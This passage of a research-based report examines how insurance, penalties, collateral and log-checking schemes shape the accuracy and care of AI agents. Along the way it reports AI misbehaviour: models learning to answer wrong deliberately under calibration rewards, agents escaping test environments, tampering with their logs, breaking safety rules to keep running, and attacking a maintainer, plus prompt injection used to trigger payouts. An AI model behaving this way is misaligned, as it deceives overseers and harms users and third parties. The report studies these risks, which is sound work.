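| Only the first 0.25 of a loss | 0.082 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Only the part above 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Coinsurance shrinks every loss in the same proportion, so honesty is still the best strategy. But it also makes the check worth only a quarter as much, so if the check costs 0.10, an uninsured forecaster would pay for it and an insured one wouldn't.

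A deductible weakens the reason to check and also rewards overclaiming. With a deductible of 0.25, the forecaster can never lose more than 0.25, and an honest 80% forecast already loses that much when the request turns out to be false. Claiming certainty instead does not increase the loss when the forecaster is wrong, and it saves 0.04 when the forecaster is right. Even a forecaster whose true belief is only 51% does best by claiming certainty. The largest possible loss without insurance is 1, and a forecaster whose true belief is 80% does best by reporting it honestly only if the deductible is above 0.80.

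A policy limit has the opposite fault. If the insurer pays the first 0.25 of every loss, a forecaster can predict 50% every time and never pay anything.

These calculations assume that whoever chooses the forecast or the threshold minimises its own expected loss. An operator might come close to doing that, but finding out whether a model does requires experiments.

### Tests on which wrong answers cost nothing

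Models often guess even when nobody is insured. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace some wrong answers to the way models learn from text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, and the threat of a penalty would not give it the missing dates. Later stages could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen enough because developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

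A test with no penalty for wrong answers in effect fully insures the model against them, because guessing can raise its score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and not much.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely abstained. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5 mini would rank higher if each wrong answer lost 0.1 points.

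*The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists two newer tests, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that take abstention into account in their scores. If developers start competing on tests like these, their models should guess less, regardless of what insurance operators buy.

### Telling a model what an error costs

The simplest way to test this is to state the penalty in the question and count how often the model abstains. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did this with 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They told each model that it could decline to answer, set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked it to maximise its expected score. The models typically got more than 10% of questions wrong but abstained on less than 1%, and abstention stayed near zero even at a penalty of 100. At a penalty of 25,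 a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −1.6 points a question, while one that never answers gets zero.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Neither the stated confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much as the penalty rose to 100. The models were very overconfident on the hardest questions, which could explain some of the answering, since a model that says it is 95% confident should answer at a penalty of 10. But even judged by their own stated confidence, the ten models' decisions on those questions agreed with the answering rule only between 12% and 62% of the time at penalties of 10 or more. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

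Slightly newer models did better in the SimpleQA experiments by Kalai and colleagues, who told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining. Credit of 75% for abstaining calls for the same strategy as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, because both make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. Stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1 point. However, at the equivalent of 3- and 9-point penalties, all four models scored worse than they would have by never answering.

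The reward for abstaining seems to matter more than the penalty for being wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", asked for a confidence score, and added some general principles about truthfulness. GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of questions to answering 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. When the researchers removed or varied parts of the prompt, the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Insurance changes only the penalty for an error, not the reward for abstaining, so a policy described in a prompt would probably have a weaker effect than the answering rule predicts.

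An increase in abstention doesn't prove that a model is weighing the stakes, either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

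Poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't explain this, because Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct. He stated the threshold too and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, they scored 0.037. Stating the stakes more often wouldn't help models like these. They are much smaller than the ones companies usually deploy, which may be why Kalai and colleagues found that the models they tested responded more.

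Earlier studies that Moon reviews had results between these. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but the increase was smaller than the best strategy required. The models made better decisions about whether to answer when the researchers posed that choice separately from the question. In a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

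The wording of a sentence about insurance in an AI agent's instructions would therefore probably affect the agent's behaviour as much as the money would. Under the same insurance policy, "errors are covered" might make a model approve more refunds, while "report any insured loss" might make it approve fewer.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can ask the model for a confidence score and have ordinary software send every answer below the threshold to staff, so the model doesn't need to follow the answering rule itself. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied the threshold in this way to the confidence that models had stated, all ten models scored better on the hardest questions. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to about zero on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

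Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. They compared it with a filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. On trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the filter. Of the answers let through, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter.

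An operator with such a filter can adjust how careful its agent is by changing the threshold. It might set the threshold at 90% without insurance and at 64% with insurance that covers 80% of losses. The lower threshold would immediately make the agent's answers less accurate, whether or not the model responds to stakes. This is the most direct way for insurance to make an AI agent less accurate. An insurer can see it more easily than most lapses in care because the threshold is a number in a settings file, and a policy could require the operator to keep it at 90%.

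The setting works only as well as the confidence score it relies on. On a second set of questions, the selector still beat the filter but did worse than never answering. Moon also set an outside filter using one set of questions and applied it to another. At a 75% threshold, that filter did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply. An insurer that required a 90% threshold would need to test the filter on questions from the operator's own customers.

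### Training with a penalty

Models respond much more strongly to a penalty in training than to one in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They repeated the training from the same starting point with penalties from 0 to 20.

With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At 10 it got fewer than 1% wrong, and at 20 it stopped answering altogether. During training with a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering most of them while still abstaining on the hard ones. This suggests it learned which puzzles it could solve, rather than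 just learning to abstain more.

The effect was smaller but still clear for a larger model on competition mathematics:

| Penalty in training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 2.75% |

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10 points, an insurer covers 90% of it, and the operator trains the model on the remaining loss. The training penalty falls from 10 to 1, and on these figures the share of wrong answers more than doubles, even though nobody has told the model about insurance. If the insurer cancelled the policy, the model would go on answering as though the penalty were 1 point until someone retrained it. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle results show how much such a mismatch can lower scores. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors carried no penalty, and −2.36 when the penalty was 20.

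Terven and colleagues had less success. They trained Qwen3-14B to decide when to answer, with rewards that depended on a stated threshold, and found no consistent gain. But they used only 504 training questions, while Mohamadi and colleagues used 80,000 puzzles. It is also easier for a model to learn when it is likely to solve a logic puzzle than to learn whether it remembers a fact. So the failure may come from the small training set or the harder task, not from the method.

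Training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states is harder than training it for a fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, and their model's responses shifted in the right direction as the stated penalty changed, but only weakly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds, and it didn't follow new ones consistently. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but still failed the test Moon had set in advance. Insurance is therefore more likely to affect a model through the penalty used in training than through a policy the model reads about later.

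Rewarding a model only for the accuracy of its confidence scores can teach it to give wrong answers deliberately. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to do this on some questions in ordinary datasets. Suppose the reward is only the Brier score, and the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right. If it tries to answer correctly and states 50% confidence, it loses 0.25 on average. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing. Adding a full point for a right answer removes this incentive, because an honest attempt then earns 0.25 on average and a deliberate error earns zero.

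Their work also shows how insurance would affect such a reward. The reward favors honest confidence only if claiming slightly more confidence adds to the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one in the ratio (1 − *c*) to *c*, where *c* is the stated confidence. Coinsurance scales both down equally, so the ratio stays the same. A deductible changes the ratio, because once the loss from a wrong answer reaches the deductible, claiming more confidence adds nothing to the uninsured loss. An operator that trained its agent on the losses left after insurance with a deductible would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence.

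### Paying for a check that protects someone else

Besides abstaining, an AI agent can take care by spending effort on a check, though the benefit may go mostly to others. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around this problem using Holmstrom's theory of teams.

In the controlled version, a model can either answer an easy question of its own for 0.35 points or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger in another AI agent's case. If it checks, the pair succeeds and earns 1 point in total, of which the model receives a set share. Checking benefits the pair at every fee in the experiment, but the model gains only if its share is more than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, the share has to be above 45%. The refund desk works the same way, since the operator keeps its review only if it bears at least half of the loss.

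Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private payoff almost exactly, never checking when that would leave it 0.05 points worse off and always checking when it would leave it 0.05 points better off. Nemotron-3 Ultra, a large open model, checked in none of 405 decisions just below the break-even point and in 404 of 405 just above it. At a fee of 0.10, cutting the share from 50% to 40% would take either model from nearly always checking to never checking. Both come close to the insured party in Parra and Winter's model, who stops taking care when it no longer benefits them.

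Other models paid for checks even when checking cost more than it returned. Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of such decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. In a separate test, both could tell which choice paid more. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Bearing a smaller share of the loss would have little effect on a model that behaves like this, much as Arrow expected professional obligation to maintain doctors' standard of care.

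But that restraint depended heavily on the setting. Malenfant also ran the full game, in which a live model replaced the scripted agent and had to pass on and act on any warning. In that version, Fable 5 checked 56% of the time when checking was free, 6% when the fee was 0.15 and never when it was 0.40. An operator can't assume that a model that paid for checks in one test will pay for them in the operator's business.

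Tuning can also remove a model's checks. Malenfant used a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. The new instructions raised the success rate of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22% to 100%, but the model went from checking at 51% of opportunities to 0.3%. The instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A refund agent could stop checking in the same way if its operator tuned it to minimise the operator's own costs. An insured operator would have less reason to notice, because the insurer would pay for most of the errors that exposed the problem.

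The points in this game count toward the model's own score, whereas an insurance payout goes to the operator. The results show that some models respond to a stake of their own when the instructions give them one, but not that a model would check less because its operator had bought insurance.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents become less careful or less accurate when told that an insurer will cover their mistakes. Two related studies do not answer the question.

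In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 companies deciding whether to use AI and whether to insure it, with a language model making each company's decisions. After 300 simulated days, 84% of companies were using AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. An average of 1.3 companies had gone bankrupt with insurance available, compared with 4.3 without it. The companies faced the same AI errors in both versions, and the researchers held moral hazard constant, so insurance could not make anyone less careful. The simulation is therefore evidence only about how much companies use AI, and its reliability depends on how well the model imitates a company.

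Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested ten models in simulated coding, medical, financial and security dilemmas where they could finish a task by breaking a safety rule. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the models either to keep themselves running or to serve their users too loyally, and most models broke the rule in more than 65% of cases. Neither motive depends on who pays for a mistake, so the results don't show whether insurance would lead a model to break more rules.

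A direct test would cost little. A researcher could give an AI agent the same few hundred refund requests under three sets of instructions. The first would state that each wrong refund costs the company $90. The second would add that an insurer repays 80% of that. The third would instead add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, stating that the company has insured its office building. The researcher would count how often the agent looked up the order before approving, how often it passed a request to staff and how many refunds it got wrong. If both sentences about insurance changed the agent's behaviour by the same amount, the wording would explain the change. If only the sentence about refund cover changed it, the model would be responding to who pays, and the answering rule would give a benchmark for the size of that response.

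Until someone runs that test, an operator can avoid the risk by keeping its insurance policy out of the agent's instructions and files, and by training the agent on the full cost of its errors instead of only the part the operator pays.

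## Policies and collateral for AI agents

The operator knows what insurance it has bought, even if the AI agent is never told about it. How careful the operator stays depends on how much of a loss its contract leaves it to pay. In late 2026, most cover for AI agents comes from older business policies that don't mention AI agents. A small market for policies that name AI has also developed, and researchers have designed schemes in which operators set aside their own money before the agent starts work.

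### Older policies that never mention AI

Insurers call cover silent when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name. Trout and colleagues found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover in cyber, professional and general liability policies, and CSIS gives their figure as more than 90%. Insurers didn't consider AI agents when they set these premiums, so a refund company pays the same whether it reviews every request or none. American banks likewise once paid the same rate for deposit insurance regardless of the risks they took.

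Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers did so adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

An operator with silent cover might still take care because it doubts that the insurer will pay. If the insurer's decision doesn't depend on how careful the operator was, the refund company keeps its $3,000 review only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at least 50%. An operator that assumes its policy will pay doesn't have this reason to keep a review.

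Pricing is lacking partly because insurers know little about their customers' AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers collect little data on AI use and can't always tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business. Known losses also vary too much to give a useful average. CSIS's examples range from the C$812, including interest and fees, that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

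### New exclusions

Many insurers have responded by seeking permission to remove AI from their older policies. According to CSIS, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage by April 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. In July it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Insurers don't always apply the exclusions they seek, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed.

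An exclusion leaves the operator with the whole loss, so it has the same reason to be careful as an uninsured company. But some exclusions also apply to allegations. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it could refuse a claim merely because the claimant alleged that AI was involved. Careful review can't prevent a false allegation, so this part of the wording discourages companies from using AI agents, however well they check them.

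Exclusions encourage care only if operators know about them. Fenwick, an American law firm, warns that insurers may be quietly narrowing cover through revised standard forms and tighter definitions. An operator that wrongly believes it is covered may skip its checks and then have to pay the whole loss.

Other insurers keep AI losses in the policy but cap them with a sub-limit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. If the refund company had a $1 million policy with a $50,000 sub-limit for AI and no deductible, it would bear $50,000 of a $100,000 loss, just enough to make review worthwhile, but nothing on losses of $50,000 or less. The law firm Ropes & Gray also reports that some insurers now cover only customers who disclose how they use and govern AI. A customer with poor governance then risks a refused claim as well as a higher premium.

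### Losses with no hacker

Cyber policies usually pay after a security event, such as an intruder getting into a server. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. Reuters reported that August on how insurers were responding (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026).

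Coverage is harder to determine when nobody broke in. For example, a company might let an AI agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose customer data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start. CSIS adds that coverage may depend on how the policy defines "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for losses an AI agent causes.

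MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording, mostly to clarify how existing terms apply to AI. QBE says its cyber policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some in the industry are discussing two narrow exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once. The other would apply when an AI agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may treat as outside cyber cover.

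These exclusions would have very different effects on care. An agent that approves bad refunds with access its operator gave it is working as designed, and the operator can prevent many such errors by reviewing refunds. Leaving those losses with the operator encourages care. But one operator can do little about a fault in a model that thousands of companies share, so excluding those losses would expose operators to more risk without making them much more careful. Insurers may still exclude them because such a fault could bankrupt an insurer.

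### What the new policies leave with the operator

Specialist insurers sell cover that names AI explicitly. The table uses CSIS's account of the market.

| Cover | Published terms | What the operator still bears |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million per customer for underperformance, false answers and regulatory violations | Losses above the limit, plus any deductible |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Up to $50 million per customer | Losses above the limit, plus any deductible |
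| Munich Re's aiSure | Pays when a model misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Errors within the agreed rate |
| Testudo | Pays for lawsuits over generative AI | Losses that never lead to a lawsuit |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Covers data poisoning, usage rights infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but only for a company's own generative models | All losses from models it gets from others |

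Insurers don't appear to have published a deductible, a coinsurance percentage or the full exclusions for any of these products. The published limits matter to large companies, but the missing numbers matter more to the refund company, because the size of its deductible determines whether it keeps its review.

Munich Re's trigger works much like a deductible on the error rate. Suppose the agreed rate for a refund agent is 5%, the agent handles 10,000 requests, and each error costs $90. If it gets 7% wrong, the operator bears the cost of the first 500 errors, or $45,000. If the policy repaid the full cost of the other 200, the insurer would pay $18,000. The operator would have a financial reason to cut errors while the rate was below 5%, but none to stop it rising from 7% to 9%.

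AXA XL's restriction excludes most operators because they use models that other companies trained. CSIS says an insurer can check a company's governance and training data more easily when the company controls its own model. The operators that insurers find hardest to inspect therefore have the fewest policies to choose from.

In September 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms covering AI agent losses that standard cyber and general liability policies miss (Rosanes 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

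According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If that works, the operator's weaker incentive to be careful matters less, because Harbor would both pay for errors and do much of the checking.

### ElevenLabs and the AIUC-1 tests

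The best-documented insurance policy for AI agents belongs to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1, a set of requirements that AIUC launched in 2025. Businesses use its platform to build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, and the company says the platform runs more than three million of them.

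ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk to qualify. Testers based the scenarios on documented failures, such as false answers and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. ElevenLabs says the results confirm that its agents are robust, but its announcement gives no pass rate.

If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still fail up to about 0.7% of the time on similar cases, at the 95% confidence level. The tests are deliberately hard, so the failure rate on ordinary calls is probably lower, but nobody can work it out from the test scores alone.

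ElevenLabs' announcement also leaves out the policy's limit, deductible, exclusions and premium, so outsiders can't judge how much of a loss ElevenLabs would bear. Even if the limit were $50 million, the most AIUC offers per customer, a fault that hit every agent on the platform would leave about $17 of cover per agent.

AIUC's founders present the price of insurance as the incentive to improve. In an interview with Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compared an AI system that passes the audit to a car that gets a better insurance rate for having airbags and anti-lock brakes. Such pricing gives companies a reason to improve their systems before they buy cover. ElevenLabs says that one customer, which built a voice agent for property inquiries, earned its certificate in four weeks and made the agent more secure in the process.

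The comparison with airbags fits less well after purchase, because airbags stay in a car while an operator can quickly change an agent's instructions. AIUC retests agents every quarter, between annual audits. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate chooses which agent and tools the audit covers. The company also chooses its auditor.

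AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when payments from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The strength of that argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Kvist says in ElevenLabs' announcement that "leading insurers" are offering cover to certified companies, which suggests that other insurers may pay much of each loss. AIUC would then mainly risk its reputation and future business.

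### Pricing cover from the agent's own actions

Tests measure what an AI agent might do, but its logs show what it did. In June 2026 Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, proposed pricing cover from these records. Their method scores each action by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is and how clearly the agent caused it. An action that only reads data can't produce a claim. The method then adds the customer's circumstances, since the same database change may be harmless at one company and ruinous at another. The expected claim is

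*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is the degree to which the loss is attributable to the agent, and *S* is the size of the loss. *D* is the deductible, *C* is the policy limit and *ρ* is the share of the remainder that the insured keeps. Suppose a $100,000 loss has a 5% chance of happening and is entirely attributable to the agent. With a $20,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit and a 20% share, the insurer pays $40,000 after a loss, so the expected claim is $2,000. The operator bears the other $60,000, which is more than the refund company would need to bear to keep its review.

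In a simulated set of customers, basing prices on action records cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under a single price for everyone, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. But the researchers generated the losses from their own rules rather than real claims, so prices and losses shared many of the same assumptions. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, the risk score picked the riskier of two runs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

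When the records were used to trigger a review before a risky action as well as to set accurate prices, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72% on 1,000 real coding records. Accurate prices alone did not reduce the largest losses. This supports using the records to prevent losses as well as to set premiums.

The proposed trigger calls for review when the expected saving in claims is greater than the cost of the review, but claims exclude whatever the operator bears. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a $4,000 loss, a review costs $50 and the deductible is $5,000. Review would save $400 on average, but the insurer would pay none of that loss, so the action would go ahead without review. The operator would need a second trigger based on the whole loss.

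Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a fixed job and bounded permissions, because an insurer can't learn much from the records of an agent whose work keeps changing. They didn't test whether operators become more careful when an insurer reads their logs. In Jin and Vasserman's study, drivers drove more safely while the insurer tracked them.

### Escrow and collateral

An operator can also protect its customers by posting collateral, which is money it hands over in advance and loses if it fails to perform. This preserves the operator's incentive to be careful because the operator, not an insurer, pays the part of the loss that the collateral covers.

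Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose rules for such payments called the Agentic Risk Standard. If an AI agent only produces something, such as a report, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until the work passes an agreed evaluation, and the customer gets it back if the work fails. If the agent has to handle the customer's money, escrow of the fee isn't enough, because the money may be gone before anyone can evaluate the result. The customer can then pay an underwriter a premium to cover the money, and the underwriter can require the operator to post collateral. If either side refuses these terms, the job goes ahead only if the customer signs to accept the full risk.

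In their example, a customer asks an AI agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the operator posts $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the $10 and the agreement covers the whole sum, the customer gets back $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. The operator loses $3, its collateral and its fee, so it has a much weaker incentive to avoid the loss than if it had to bear all $10.

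Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which operators failed 15% of the time on average. The underwriter asked for more collateral as the estimated risk rose, and operators were less willing to post larger sums. The underwriter also added a loading of up to 100% to the premium.

| | No loading | 100% loading |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who chose cover | 44.6% | 12.6% |
| Fall in average customer losses | 61% | 24% |

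With no loading, the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt even though it knew each operator's true risk, because premiums that only match average payouts leave no margin for above-average losses. It ended with $3,419 at a 10% loading and $9,431, its best result, at 60%.

The scheme could attract many customers and still be unsound. When the underwriter failed to recognise any risk, 82% of customers chose cover, and the underwriter ended up more than $67,000 in debt.

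The number of failures also fell, by 12% to 23% depending on the loading, because some operators refused to post collateral and their customers then cancelled. The simulation fixed each operator's failure rate in advance, so it can't show whether collateral makes operators more careful.

Basing collateral on estimated risk could even make operators less careful. Under one tested collateral schedule, an operator with an estimated 15% chance of failure posts about $38 on a $100 job, while one with a 2% chance posts about $14. Suppose skipping a $1 check would raise either operator's chance of failure by five percentage points. Ignoring the fee, skipping the check would cost the riskier operator an average of $1.89 in collateral, but the safer one only $0.71. The safer operator would therefore save money by skipping the check that may have earned it the low requirement, until the underwriter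 noticed and asked for more collateral.

### Promises checked against logs

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes insurance without an insurer. The operator makes a promise that a program can check, such as that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The operator also deposits a reserve on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can alter, and sets a payout for each breach. In the paper's example, the reserve is 1 ether, a digital currency, and each payout is 0.1 ether, so the reserve can pay ten claims before later ones have to wait for new deposits.

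Software records each action the agent takes through its tools and sends the user a signed code that would reveal any later change to the record. This is useful because AI agents sometimes tamper with their own logs. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, according to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues.

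A user who finds a breach files a claim. The operator has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which runs the check. If the record is missing or altered, the reserve pays the user as if the agent had broken the promise. Operators therefore have a reason to keep complete logs, unlike the hacked companies whose lawyers preferred to have nothing in writing.

The researchers tested how often the checks caught violations in recorded runs of AI agents. They then changed some of the agents' software to keep better records, for example by asking for a customer's consent in a fixed format instead of in conversation.

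| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions from an attacker | 427 | 93% | not tested |
| Customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The 79.8% figure assumes no change on the attacks. The checks also flagged 6.7% of runs without a violation, or 7.4% with better records. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the check flagged the message because the address wasn't on the approved list.

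The customer service test is the closest to the refund desk. If each payout equalled the harm and every affected user filed a claim, the operator would bear about 18% of the harm with ordinary records and 60% with better ones. The refund company needs to bear half of a loss to keep its review, which it might do only with the better records. But some users won't notice a breach, so an operator would have to set payouts above the harm to have the same incentive.

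The scheme covers only rules that a program can check. The researchers reviewed nine real incidents and judged that checking promises to follow such rules might have caught at least part of eight, if the agents had recorded the right details. The eight included a deleted database and a mistaken transfer of about $450,000 in digital tokens. In the ninth, an agent wrote an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and no program can reliably decide whether an article is defamatory.

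### Users who stop checking

When an operator guarantees its agent's work, users have less reason to watch it, as insured depositors had less reason to watch their banks. Suppose an AI agent is about to pay a $100 bill and has a 2% chance of paying the wrong company. The user could catch the mistake by reading the details first, which takes a minute that they value at $1. Reading them saves an unprotected user $2 on average. It saves nothing for a user who would get the full $100 back, and a user who would get a fixed $150 is better off when the agent makes the mistake.

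Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the underwriter can approve the release of money in place of the user, if the user has already agreed to pay the premium. An underwriter that pays for failures has good reason to check the payment closely, but the user often knows better which company should get the money.

Verifiable agent insurance keeps some of the user's incentive to be careful. One of its standard promises is that the agent won't take destructive actions without permission, so if a user approves a deletion without reading the request, the agent hasn't broken the promise and the user bears the loss. But this gives the operator a reason to ask for permission constantly, because every approval moves risk to the user. People who see dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

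Users can also provoke a violation to get paid, for instance by planting hidden instructions in an email that the agent will read. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues deliberately pay such claims, because an agent should keep its promises whatever someone tells it to do. The payout then rewards users for finding weaknesses and gives the operator a strong reason to fix them. But a user can profit without having lost anything. In the attack tests, the checks caught 251 successful attacks on one small model, out of 949 combinations of task and attack. If every combination were open to users, a $100 payout would earn them about $26 per attempt on average.

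The scheme limits the damage by paying each user only once per promise in each session. An operator that knows a reliable way to make its agent break a promise can also abuse the scheme by filing claims against itself, taking back the reserve before real users are paid. Anyone can see that the reserve is empty, so the operator could probably do this only once before losing its reputation.

Users must put up a bond with each claim, which they lose to the operator if the verifier finds no violation. This deters people from filing claims blindly in the hope of a false alarm. If 7.4% of clean sessions trigger one, a user who files claims on them at random loses money on average when the bond is above about 8% of the payout. The bond does less to deter users who know the rule, because the same record always produces the same verdict and they can often predict it. It also doesn't deter someone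 who has provoked a real violation, since they get the bond back along with the payout.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that pays for measured losses instead of a fixed sum. If an AI agent deletes too much of a database, the system first tries to restore it from a backup, then pays for what is still missing under a formula agreed in advance. A user who provoked the deletion would gain little, because they would get back roughly what they had lost. The operator's collateral must cover the most it could owe on all open actions. In tests on a database, the system cut uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points compared with one that relied only on permissions and local repair. An ordinary escrow account did equally well, so using a blockchain helps only when the parties don't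 trust anyone to hold the money.

The scheme leaves out data leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably bound or repair those losses. It probably wouldn't cover a mistaken refund that a customer has already withdrawn.

Users could still exaggerate a measured loss. Claimants therefore post a bond, and anyone who thinks a claim is false can challenge it by posting another. The winner takes the loser's bond. A challenge is worthwhile if the challenger's confidence that the claim is false is above

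*p*\* = (*γ* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *γ*)

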